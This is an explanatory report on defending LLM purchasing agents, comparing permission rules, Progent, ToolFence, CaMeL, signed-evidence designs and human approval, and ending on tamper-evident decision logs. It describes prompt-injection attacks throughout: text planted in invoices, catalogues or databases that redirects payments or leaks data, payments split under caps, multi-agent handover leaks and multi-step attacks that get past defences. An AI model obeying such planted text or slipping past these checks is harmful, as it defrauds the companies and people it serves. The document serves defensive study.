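The simplest design is a fixed list of permitted actions with a cap and a budget. Anyone can read the rules, and checking an action against them takes almost no time. Their effectiveness depends on how much of each request they cover.

Li and colleagues tested this with 285 unauthorised requests and 227 legitimate ones. A rule that checked only which tool the agent was using let through 89% of the unauthorised requests. Also checking where sensitive values such as the recipient came from reduced this to 81%. Adding a check on the stage of the task reduced it to 41%, and limiting how often the agent could use each permission reduced it to under 2%. None of these versions refused a legitimate request.

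These percentages depend heavily on the mix of requests. The researchers added requests made at the wrong stage and repeats of earlier requests, and those two kinds seem to make up most of the set. The experiment still shows that a list of tool names achieves little when the attacker wants the agent to use a tool it already has, as in the purchasing agent's case.

Five unauthorised requests passed every version. All came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. Similarly, a fraudster could phone the purchasing manager and persuade her to have the agent pay a false account, and a check that trusts whatever she asks for cannot catch this.

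Lists can also be too strict. In the same paper's AgentDojo tests, one defence had an LLM choose the tools for each task in advance and removed the rest. Attacks succeeded only 1.5% of the time, but the agent completed 48.3% of ordinary tasks, down from 66.3% without a defence.

It is easy to leave gaps when writing the rules for these checks. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) includes an audit of the policies for 24 points at which an agent's actions take effect, covering 149 data fields. The audit initially found 18 problems, half of them high severity. Some policies set no limit on where the agent could send something, and others accepted approvals in ordinary language.

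Oswal and Cadeddu's system refuses any action it has no definition for, since nobody can list in advance everything an agent will attempt. It shows refused actions to an operator, who can then define them. The operator's list has one entry per type of action, because an agent may retry a refused action endlessly and would otherwise fill the list. Each entry includes the names of the action's parameters but not their values, since nobody has yet decided which values are sensitive.

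### Rules written for each task

Fixed rules have to be loose enough for every task the agent might do. Progent, the system by Shi and colleagues, uses an LLM to write narrower rules for each task. Suppose the manager asks the agent to pay the paper supplier's latest invoice. This LLM is given only her request and the list of available tools, so an attacker has had no chance to influence it. Its first rules might only allow the agent to search for that supplier's invoices. Software outside the model then checks every tool call against the rules, blocks any they don't allow, and returns an explanation so the agent can try another way.

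Once the agent has found the invoice, it needs permission to pay. The LLM proposes new rules, but by now it may have read text planted by an attacker. Progent therefore compares the old and new rules with a solver, a program that can prove whether one set of logical conditions implies another. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the old rules P allow and A(P′) the set that the new rules P′ allow, the change takes effect automatically only when

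A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that the new rules allow nothing that the old ones refused. Any other change needs approval. The agent's authority can therefore only shrink between approvals, even if an attacker has taken in the LLM that writes the rules.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another benchmark, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9% across ten kinds of agent. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in these tests to imitate a careless user, so the 1.0% reflects how well the LLM writes rules and does not depend on the solver's guarantee. The LLM's initial rules alone reduced the rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the rule changes on AgentDojo were expansions. Attacks aimed at the rule-writing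 LLM raised the success rate only slightly. The evaluation doesn't cover added delay, although writing and updating the rules requires extra LLM calls.

A more serious gap for a purchasing agent is that Progent is not designed to stop an attacker who persuades the agent to favour one legitimate option over another. The researchers left two attacks of this kind out of their AgentDojo tests. They argue that anyone who controls the information could mislead a human too. That is fair, but choosing between suppliers is much of a purchasing agent's job, and a supplier could plant text in its catalogue to win every order without breaking Progent's rules.

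*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on the quality of its policies, and that planted text might cause an update to loosen them. The solver flags any loosening, but this helps only if the approver rejects it. A malicious expansion can be hard to tell from a legitimate one, because both reach the approver as a request to pay some account.

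ToolFence also has an LLM write rules from the user's request, and it adds conditions on where each sensitive value may come from. For example, a recipient might have to match the one in the manager's request or appear in the bill she pointed to. Without these conditions, the share of attacks that succeeded on ASB rose from 5.1% to 24.0% with Llama 3.3 70B. A separate LLM can approve permissions that the initial rules left out. Without that option, the agent completed 35.8% of tasks under attack, compared with 44.3% with it and 40.1% with no defence. Li and colleagues compared ToolFence with eleven other defences, but not with Progent.

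### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses two LLMs so that the one that plans never reads outside material. As Peters-Gill and colleagues describe it, a privileged LLM sees the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A quarantined LLM reads emails, web pages and invoices but has no tools. Other software runs the program and tracks where each value came from.

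To handle the paper supplier's invoice, the program might fetch it, have the quarantined LLM extract the amount, compare that amount with the order and pay if the two match. Text hidden in the invoice could change the extracted amount, and so affect whether the program pays. But it could not add a step, because the program was complete before either model saw the invoice.

If the program also takes the account number from the invoice, an attacker can redirect the payment with a false number, without adding a step. CaMeL handles this by checking each tool call against policies on the data it uses. The company could require account numbers to come from its own supplier register. It could also forbid emails that contain anything derived from a confidential contract, unless the recipient is allowed to read that contract.

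Li and colleagues, who developed a competing system, tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with four models, and no attack succeeded. On their other three benchmarks, which include attacks through tool descriptions and stored memory, between 10.4% and 35.2% of attacks on CaMeL with Qwen3-max succeeded. The agent also completed far fewer tasks on AgentDojo. With Qwen3-max, it finished 43.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 66.3% undefended, and took 81.7 seconds on average instead of 6.31. The loss may be smaller with stronger models, because Peters-Gill and colleagues found that an extended version of CaMeL reduced task completion less as models became more capable.

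CaMeL's protection can disappear when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, planted an instruction in the database, and asked the system to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. The instruction never reached the coordinating agent's planner, but that agent's program pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The purchasing agent would run the same risk if it copied a sub-agent's price summary into its instructions to a payment agent.

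Their remedy is to send instructions and outside data through separate channels, so that the receiving agent's planner gets only the instructions. On a benchmark of multi-agent tasks, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with the separate channels. The last improvement is small, but an attacker who knows the design could target the handover. The researchers ran these tests without any data policies, so the results don't show whether these defences would stop redirected payments.

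Planning everything in advance also becomes harder when the agent operates a computer through its screen rather than through a few well-defined tools. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that plans for such work averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with 5 on AgentDojo. They also had about 40 branches, compared with 4, because the planner has to allow for many possible screen states.

### Evidence from separate parties

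The designs so far check what a request contains and where its values came from, but they cannot check whether the ordered paper was delivered. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes requiring an agent to present evidence of such facts before it can do anything irreversible. Accounts departments have long done something similar by matching an invoice against the purchase order and the delivery note.

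Applied to a purchase, the process would run as follows.

1. The agent declares that it wants to pay the invoice. A central service, which Salfeld-Nebgen calls the hub, issues a random identifier for this payment and lists the evidence it requires.
2. The agent asks the ordering system to confirm the order, the warehouse to confirm the delivery and the supplier register to confirm the bank account. Each replies with a signed statement that includes the identifier and an expiry time.
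3. The hub verifies the signatures, rejects any statement that has expired or belongs to another payment, and makes sure that nothing is missing.
4. The hub evaluates a fixed rule on the confirmed facts. If the rule permits the payment, the hub either makes it or gives the agent a token for that payment alone.

The agent carries the evidence but cannot forge it, because it has none of the signing keys. In Salfeld-Nebgen's example, an agent wants to release new software to customers. A Cedar rule requires that the tests passed and covered at least 80% of the code, that at least two people approved the change, that no review comments remain open and that a scan found no serious vulnerabilities.

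A signature proves who made a statement, but the statement can still be wrong. If a warehouse clerk confirms a delivery that never came, the hub will accept the confirmation. Facts can also change between the confirmation and the payment, so confirmations should expire quickly. Salfeld-Nebgen has built a proof of concept but reports no tests of how many attacks it stops, how many legitimate actions it blocks or how long it takes. He expects the overhead to be too high for routine, high-volume work.

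AgentBound, a framework by Kaul and colleagues, checks each action against the permissions delegated in the agent's token, a signed set of rules from the agent's owner, and the receiving site's description of what the action does and whether it can be reversed. Each source leads to a verdict of permit, review or deny, and the strictest verdict applies. If the token permits an advertising campaign but the owner's rules call for review, the campaign waits for a person's approval. That approval satisfies the owner's rules but cannot override a denial from either of the other two sources. The owner's rules can cover circumstances that a token usually leaves out, such as a period when the company makes no refunds.

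Kaul and colleagues specify a benchmark that would measure how often forbidden actions get past AgentBound, but have not yet published results. They also state that AgentBound does not defend against prompt injection itself. It would stop a payment only if the payment broke one of the three sets of rules.

Oswal and Cadeddu describe a system that checks each action against Cedar rules that the customer writes. It is running in a few private pilots. They say their paper is not an evaluation, and they report costs they did not measure. No published test has shown that either their system or AgentBound prevents more harm than a simple cap and budget.

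| Design | Tested by | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | Li and colleagues, AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 66.3% | 21.2% | 6.31 s |
| ToolFence | Li and colleagues, same test | 64.3% | 0% | 10.3 s |
| CaMeL | Li and colleagues, same test | 43.1% | 0% | 81.7 s |
| Progent | Shi and colleagues, AgentDojo, GPT-4o | About the same as undefended | 1.0%, down from 39.9% | Not measured |
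| Evidence from separate parties | Proof of concept only | No results | No results | No results |
| AgentBound | Benchmark specified only | No results | No results | No results |
| Five Primitives | Private pilots only | No results | No results | No results |

Progent's row can't be compared directly with the rows above it, because the researchers used a different model and a slightly different set of attacks. The times come from 200 AgentDojo runs. ToolFence looks best overall, but its developers ran the comparison, and an independent test could give different results.

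### Permitted actions that do harm together

Checking payments one at a time can miss a theft that is split across several of them. For example, an attacker could set up a false supplier and get the purchasing agent to pay it $499 ten times on a Sunday, when the company orders nothing else. Each payment would be under the $500 cap, and the $4,990 total would be within the $5,000 budget.

A limit per supplier would catch it. The company could add a second rule:

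```
forbid (
  principal == Agent::"purchasing",
  action == Action::"pay",
  resource
) when {
  context.supplierIsNew &&
  context.paidToSupplier + context.amount > 1000
};
```

In Cedar, a rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that permits it. The first two payments total $998 and go through. The third would bring the total to $1,497, so the software refuses it, and the attacker gets about a fifth of what he would otherwise have received. The limit works only if `paidToSupplier` covers all payments to date and a supplier stays "new" until a buyer has confirmed it. If the total reset daily, the attacker could collect $998 a day.

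The attacker could respond by inventing five suppliers and sending two bills from each, which brings the total back to $4,990. The company could then limit what the agent pays to all new suppliers combined. Each limit stops a pattern that somebody has thought of but also hinders some honest business. For example, a legitimate new supplier with a first bill of $1,200, split into three payments, would now have to wait for a buyer's approval.

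Tracking spending doesn't catch other harmful combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential contract and then emailing a supplier, when each action is allowed on its own. CaMeL's data policies address this case because the software tracks where the text of the email came from. An agent may also act in the wrong order, such as by paying for goods before they arrive. ToolFence's check on the stage of a task can catch this, and so can a rule that requires evidence of delivery before payment.

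In the test results, the defenses are weakest against attacks spread over a sequence of steps. On AgentLAB with Qwen3-max, 29.4% of attacks succeeded against ToolFence and 35.2% against CaMeL, compared with 76.3% against an undefended agent. Li and colleagues explain that an attacker can spread a story over several records until the harmful action looks like a necessary part of the job. The LLM that reviews requests for further permissions may then approve one that is too broad. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that his own design has the same limitation, since an agent could split a harmful goal into steps that each have proper evidence. He compares such an agent to a doctor who follows every procedure while prescribing for an improper purpose, and suggests that people review unusual patterns.

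### The cost of checking

An O'Reilly article argues that checking every decision is unworkable because delays add up over many steps, the control system becomes a single point of failure and false alarms block harmless work. Eventually, teams bypass the controls to keep things running. The article recommends letting routine actions proceed within limits that someone has authorised in advance and can withdraw. Only actions that are irreversible or cross a trust boundary would wait for a separate decision. The article gives no measurements of the problem or the remedy.

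Available measurements suggest that the delay a check adds depends mainly on whether it involves an LLM. In *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, one step of the check takes about 0.16 milliseconds, while complete requests to hosted models took between 9 and 15 seconds. If each of the purchasing agent's 40 daily payments took as long as an average AgentDojo run, ToolFence would add less than 3 minutes of waiting per day and CaMeL about 50 minutes. Neither delay would matter much for office supplies, provided the agent still completed the work. A driverless taxi couldn't wait even the 4 seconds that ToolFence adds, so any check on its steering must be simple and run on board.

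Authorising actions in advance did well in one of Li and colleagues' experiments, which tested Llama 3.3 70B on the ASB benchmark. When an LLM judged every action, tasks took 3.6 times as long as with no defence, and 7.0% of attacks succeeded. With ToolFence, which uses the judge only for actions that its existing rules don't cover, tasks took 1.8 times as long, and 5.1% of attacks succeeded. ToolFence saves some of this time by reusing earlier approvals. It stores only the form of an approved action, such as a payment whose recipient and amount both come from the user, and checks the actual values every time.

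For the purchasing agent, this means that authorising routine payments in advance should spare people and LLMs from considering each one, while the software still compares every payment with the cap and the budget. Those comparisons take very little computation, so the company would gain little by running them less often. The company also needs a more precise definition of "routine" than the O'Reilly article's, which puts actions that affect external systems or users on the slow path and so would include every payment to a supplier. The company might instead treat a payment as routine if it is under $200 and goes to a supplier it has paid before, and require delivery evidence for all other payments.

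Oswal and Cadeddu report other drawbacks. Each agent needs a companion program to obtain its credentials, and they call this the biggest obstacle to adoption they have met. The first agent takes several times as much code as an unchecked one, although later agents can reuse most of it. The checking service also has to see details of each action, and refusing actions by default does not limit how much data it receives. They concede that simpler checks inside the agent are enough when the list of actions is short and fixed, everything stays within one organisation and no outsider will ever need proof of what happened.

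Their system fails closed, so an outage in the checking service stops every agent that depends on it. If an agent more critical than the purchasing agent shares the service, the company has to make the service as reliable as that agent needs to be.

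## When a person must approve an action

A policy check can hold a payment until a buyer approves it, but the company has to decide which payments to hold. If it holds all 40 payments a day and each takes a buyer three minutes to review, the buyer spends two hours a day on payments that average $100. If it holds none, a forged change of bank details may go unnoticed until after the company has paid.

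### Which actions should wait

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests that a person approve actions that are high-stakes, irreversible, unusual for the agent or beyond a limit the user has set. Its examples of irreversible actions include sending messages and making payments, which would cover most of what the purchasing agent does.

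Reversibility is a matter of degree, though. A regular supplier will usually return a duplicate payment, but a fraudster will keep the money. Separately, the more unusual an action is, the more likely it is that something is wrong, so a first payment to a new supplier deserves more suspicion than the fiftieth payment of the same amount to an old one.

Who bears the loss also matters. The company can reasonably decide to risk $100 of its own money. But if the agent emails an employee's personal details to the wrong supplier, it harms someone who never accepted the risk, and little of that harm appears in the company's accounts. The company should count other people's losses when it sets its thresholds, or it will send too few actions for review.

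### When a review pays for itself

A review is worth its cost when

chance of harm × share of harms the reviewer catches × loss > cost of the review

Suppose 0.5% of payments are harmful, a reviewer catches 80% of those, and a review costs $2 (three minutes at $40 an hour). The break-even loss is $2 ÷ (0.005 × 0.8) = $500. The agent's payments are capped at $500, so reviewing even the largest would only break even, and reviewing an average one would prevent 40 cents of expected loss for $2 of work. If the reviewer is tired and catches only 40% of harmful payments, the break-even loss rises to $1,000.

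A change to a supplier's bank details can cause a loss larger than the agent's budget. Suppose the accounts department pays the supplier $20,000 a month, using the same register as the agent. A false account number could divert a whole month's payment before the supplier complains. The agent's $5,000 budget would not limit the loss, because the agent isn't making those payments. With the same percentages, a review prevents $80 of expected loss, enough to pay for two hours of work, so the buyer can afford to phone the supplier on a number the company already had.

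The formula is a rough estimate. It undervalues catching the first payment in an attack, which can stop the rest. It also leaves out the harm from delays and from the reviewer refusing legitimate actions.

### What the approver must see

Many prompts give the approver little information about the action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, finds that most prompts in products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Tencent's coding assistant, one of IMDA's case studies, adds a plain-language explanation. For a long database command, it might explain that the command makes a compressed backup and leaves the original unchanged.

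Even an exact description of an action may not be enough for a reviewer to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Because of instructions hidden in a vendor's note, the agent fills a file called report.csv with the full invoice data instead of the totals. It then requests approval to send the auditor this file. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer would have to know where the file's contents came from to see the problem.

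The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The same, plus the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
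| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence or two | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The further improvement with the last prompt may be due to chance, because the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points and its interval included zero. Where a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two prompts. Half the requests in the study were bad, a far larger share than real reviewers see, so real reviewers would probably be less suspicious than these volunteers.

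With the best prompt, people refused 14.2% of legitimate requests (third column). If each wrongful refusal costs the company $10 in delay and rework, the cost of a review rises by about $1.41, and the threshold, the break-even loss, rises from $500 to about $850.

For the bank change, a good request would show the old and new account numbers, the message that prompted the change and the $20,000 that would go to the new account over the next month. As with the policy check, the software should take these facts from the company's own records. It should ask for approval again if any detail changes later. The request should also offer alternatives, such as keeping the old account until someone has phoned the supplier. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests showing whether the user could recover from the action.

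Requiring approval doesn't help if the approver can't judge the proposed action. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that asking for approval is workable in its coding agent because most users are developers who can read commands. In its product for general office work, the company instead confines the agent to a sealed environment with folders the user has chosen.

### If nobody answers

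A system that holds actions for approval needs a rule for when the approver is unavailable. IMDA recommends refusing by default when supervisors are unreachable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar rule in Claude Code's automatic mode. After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks a person. If the agent is running without anyone to ask, the software ends the process.

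In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli argues that if a weapon acts unless someone stops it, any action it finishes before a person can intervene is in practice unauthorised. He proposes instead that a mechanism outside the AI model hold each high-stakes action for a fixed time and abort it if authorisation has not arrived by then. Low-stakes, reversible actions, such as repositioning or collecting more sensor data, could go ahead without waiting. A strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's explicit approval. The operator would see only four outcomes: the system acts, hands over to a person, holds or aborts.

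The proposal removes the incentive to wait for the approval window to expire. If the company's payment system automatically approved held requests after an hour, an attacker would submit requests at night. But Oktenli reports no tests and does not say how long the window should be. An enemy who jams the link to the commander could also make every held action abort.

Aborting is also unsafe when doing nothing can cause harm. Suppose an agent that guards a company's network requests approval to disconnect a server because an intruder seems to be copying files from it. The company can reconnect a server in minutes but cannot recall stolen files, so the agent should probably disconnect it first and tell someone afterwards. For a robot that gives medication, a wrong dose and a missed dose can both injure the patient, so neither proceeding nor aborting is an acceptable default, and the operator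 needs staff who will answer in time.

The comparison is easier for the purchasing agent. Letting an unreviewed bank change through has an expected loss of 0.5% × $20,000 = $100, while aborting it leaves the old account in place and may delay a supplier's payment. The choice is less clear for an urgent order, so the software could pass the order to a second buyer before the time for approval runs out.

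### Approving by habit

The 80% catch rate assumed above may be optimistic. Anthropic's engineering posts report that users approve about 93% of Claude Code permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. By themselves, these rates are weak evidence that users miss harmful actions, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of actions if only 0.5% were harmful.

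The company's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

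Anthropic ran this study to support a product change. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake, which could matter a great deal. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount contrary information. Nine studies found it and four did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, and the evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) likewise found that members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases, compared with 3.9% for West Point cadets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra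 work.

A buyer who is responsible for the company's money may therefore do better than Anthropic's testers. Still, professionals seem to develop the habit in their own work. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. Some people stop reviewing altogether. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, 80 of which involved users who had turned on automatic approval.

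With the chance of harm still at 0.5% and a review at $2, the catch rate changes the threshold as follows.

| Reviewer | Harms caught | Break-even loss | Loss prevented per $20,000 bank change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert reviewer (assumed) | 80% | $500 | $80 |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 45% | $889 | $45 |
| Tired reviewer (assumed) | 40% | $1,000 | $40 |
| Anthropic's testers, early in a session | 17% | $2,353 | $17 |
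| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $8,000 | $5 |

Reviewing the bank change is worth its cost even in the last row. But a $5 review is a poor defence against a $20,000 fraud, and a company that relies on the buyer to stop the fraud may neglect other controls.

### Whether fewer prompts restore attention

Developers usually reply that people would pay attention if software asked them less often and only about things that matter. They have reduced the number of prompts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports 84% fewer prompts in internal use after the company put its agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and websites it can reach. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex sends actions that would leave its sandbox to a second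 agent instead of the user. OpenAI reports that sessions stop for a person roughly 200 times less often. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* reports that in a similar mode in Cursor, another coding tool, about 7% of chats interrupt the user at least once. These are the companies' own figures, and they count interruptions without measuring whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

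Two of Anthropic's findings fit the reply. Testers caught a smaller share of dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, and users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. However, a plan gives people more to disagree with, so they may reject plans out of taste as well as caution. The decline within sessions also doesn't explain most of the misses, because even testers who had seen few prompts missed about five in six dangerous commands.

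Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested the idea more directly in a preregistered study. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group judged all 18 actions. For a second group, a model allowed 8 necessary actions and left the other 10, including all 7 excessive ones, for people to judge. Although the second group had fewer actions to judge, it blocked 53.9% of the excessive ones, compared with 59.6% in the first group.

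A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and later approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about. This group saw an average of 10.9 prompts, but its blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that judged every action.

The study doesn't refute the reply, since 18 prompts in about 11 minutes may be too few to tire anyone. Some of the excessive actions were mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, and participants may have wanted them. The third group's result is less reliable because Yan assigned some later participants to it without randomisation. But the results suggest that showing fewer prompts is not enough, and the experiment by Hossain and colleagues gives more reason to improve what the prompts show.

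Long streams of prompts still cause losses that the break-even formula omits. If reviewing routine payments lowered the buyer's catch rate from 17% to 5%, the expected loss on each later $20,000 bank change would rise by $12. A payment review that just breaks even under the formula can therefore lose money overall. The company would do better to ask the buyer only about bank changes and first payments to new suppliers.

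The company should also measure whether the buyer is paying attention. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond, since few rejections or very fast responses may indicate rubber-stamping. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes deliberate friction and rotating people between tasks, but gives no test results for either. The company could measure attention more directly by copying Anthropic's experiment. Once a month, it could plant a false change of bank details that cannot take effect and record whether the buyer refuses it. If the buyer caught 6 of 12 over a year, the estimated catch rate would be 50% and the break-even loss would be $800.

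## Recording decisions so that they can be trusted later

Some months after the purchasing agent pays a bill, an auditor may ask why the company's software allowed the payment. Most software keeps an event log, which might contain the line "10:42:11, purchasing agent paid $480 to paper supplier". The auditor can learn what happened from that line, but not whether the manager's grant was still in force, how much of the budget was left or whether a buyer had approved the payment. A decision record stores these facts alongside the event.

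The difference between a log of actions and a record of decisions matters most for actions that never took effect. A log of payments omits those that the policy check refused, but ten refused payments to an unknown account in one night would be good evidence that someone has hijacked the agent. The company should therefore write a decision record for every proposed action, including those it refuses or holds.

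Oswal and Cadeddu describe another weakness of ordinary logs. The organisation whose conduct is in question also writes, stores and displays the log. Such a log is good enough for debugging, but in a dispute the other side has little reason to believe it.

### The record of one payment

With invented identifiers, the record of the $480 payment could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 November 2026: proposed 10:42:07, allowed 10:42:08, paid 10:42:11 |
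| Agent and model version | Purchasing agent, release 8; exact version and settings of its LLM |
| Principal | The company, through its purchasing manager |
| Inputs | Invoice 7731, order 5520, the warehouse's delivery confirmation; $3,900 paid in the past 24 hours, according to the payment database |
| Proposed action | Pay $480 from the office-supplies account to the paper supplier's registered account |
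| Authority relied on | Grant 204, at most $500 per payment; token valid from 10:35 to 10:50 |
| Rule version | Payment rules, version 12 |
| Result of the policy check | Allowed: $480 is within the $500 cap, and $4,380 is within the $5,000 budget |
| Approver | None required under version 12 |
| Outcome | Bank accepted the payment; bank's reference number |

The policy check's result and the payment's outcome need separate fields because the bank can reject a payment that the check allowed. They also need separate entries, because if the software wrote a single entry after paying, a crash between the two steps would leave a payment with no record. The software should record the decision first, then pay, then add the outcome under the same identifier.

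When a payment needs no approval, writing "none required" in the record is more useful than leaving a blank, which could also mean that someone skipped the approval. When a buyer does approve a payment, the record should include what the buyer saw on the screen, since the wording of a request affects how many bad requests people catch.

Inaccurate clocks can also mislead an auditor. If the payment system's clock ran ten minutes fast, a payment the agent made at 10:42 would be recorded at 10:52, after its token had expired at 10:50. To address this, a draft standard for robot recorders has the recorder store the robot's time alongside its own.

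A decision record also needs to identify the exact rules that applied. Kaul and colleagues' AgentBound framework writes a signed "governance receipt" for each action. The receipt includes the version number of the owner's rules and a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text of the rules. If someone edits version 12 without changing its number, the hash will no longer match. The receipt also identifies the delegation token and the receiving site's description of the action, and it includes the verdict from each of the three sources. Oswal and Cadeddu keep versions of action definitions too. If "refund" covers store credit this year but did not last year, an old record of a refund is ambiguous, so their system never edits a definition and links each record to the version in force at the time.

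The record shows why the software allowed the payment, but it is harder to establish why the LLM proposed it. The company can store any explanation the LLM generated, but it should label that text as model-generated and keep it separate from facts that other software confirmed.

### Replaying a decision

An auditor can check a decision by running it again on the same information. This works well for the policy check, which always gives the same result for the same inputs, but she needs the original inputs, including the rules in force at the time. Suppose the company lowers the rolling budget to $4,000 three days after the payment, which brought the total to $4,380. A replay under the new rules would refuse the payment and make it look like a violation, even though it was proper when it was made.

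The auditor also has to take the $3,900 from the record. If she recalculated it from today's database, she might miss a payment that a supplier has since returned. With the stored facts and rules, she can repeat the check without access to the agent. AgentBound's receipts are meant to allow this kind of replay.

Replaying the LLM's choice takes much more. The auditor would need everything the model read, in order: its instructions, the conversation so far, the invoice and the output of every tool. She would also need the same model version with the same settings, and the company hosting the model may have retired that version.

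Even then, the LLM may answer differently. It assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the software usually picks among them at random. Fixing the random numbers or always taking the likeliest word removes most of this variation. Small differences can remain because computers round numbers, and a server that handles several requests together may add the numbers in a different order. When two words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then change too. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists random model behaviour, differences in context and a changing environment as reasons why identical prompts can lead to different actions.

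The company has to save the LLM's original tool call, because rerunning the model may not reproduce it. Rerunning the model is still useful as an experiment. If the model proposes the same suspicious payment in 14 of 20 runs, but in none of the runs after someone removes a sentence from the invoice, that sentence is the likely cause.

### From a hash to a Merkle tree

All this assumes that nobody has altered the records. A thief who controlled the company's log could lower the recorded amount of a stolen payment or delete the entry. Cryptography can make such changes detectable, though it can't prevent them on a machine the thief controls.

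The basic tool is a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a record of any length into a 32-byte code called a hash. If anyone changes a single digit of the record, its hash is completely different, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two records with the same hash. An auditor who wrote down a record's hash last month can recalculate it today to check whether the record has changed.

Keeping a separate hash for each record would be tedious, so the software can link them in a chain. Each new hash covers the new record and the previous hash:

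Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ)

Here Xᵢ is the new record, Cᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The latest hash depends on every record so far.

A simplified version starts from zero and, for each payment, multiplies the previous value by 7, adds the amount and keeps the last three digits.

| Payment | Amount | Chain value | Chain value if someone changes the second amount to $40 |
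|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $480 | 480 | 480 |
| 2 | $460 | 820 | 400 |
| 3 | $120 | 860 | 920 |
| 4 | $95 | 115 | 535 |

An auditor who had noted only the last value, 115, would see that something earlier had changed. But the thief could easily defeat this toy rule by also changing the third amount to $60, which would return the third value to 860 and the fourth to 115. With a real hash function, finding such a compensating change is infeasible.

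Chains become cumbersome in long logs. To prove that one record belongs to the chain, the company has to send a hash for every record between that record and the hash the auditor holds. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) calculated that a random event in a log of 80 million would require 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes.

A Merkle tree shortens the proof that a record is in the log. The software hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash remains, called the root. In a log of eight records, the company can prove to an auditor who holds the root that record 3 is included.

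1. The company sends record 3, the hash of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8.
2. The auditor hashes record 3 and joins the result with the hash of record 4. Hashing the pair gives the combined hash of records 3 and 4.
3. She joins that with the hash for records 1 and 2, which gives the hash for records 1 to 4.
4. She joins that with the hash for records 5 to 8, which gives the root. If it matches the root she holds, record 3 was in the log in exactly this form.

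The proof for eight records took three hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A million records need about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes per hash, that proof is 640 bytes long, while the average proof for a chain with as many records is 16 megabytes. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), a programmer's introduction to such logs, describes the same logarithmic growth.

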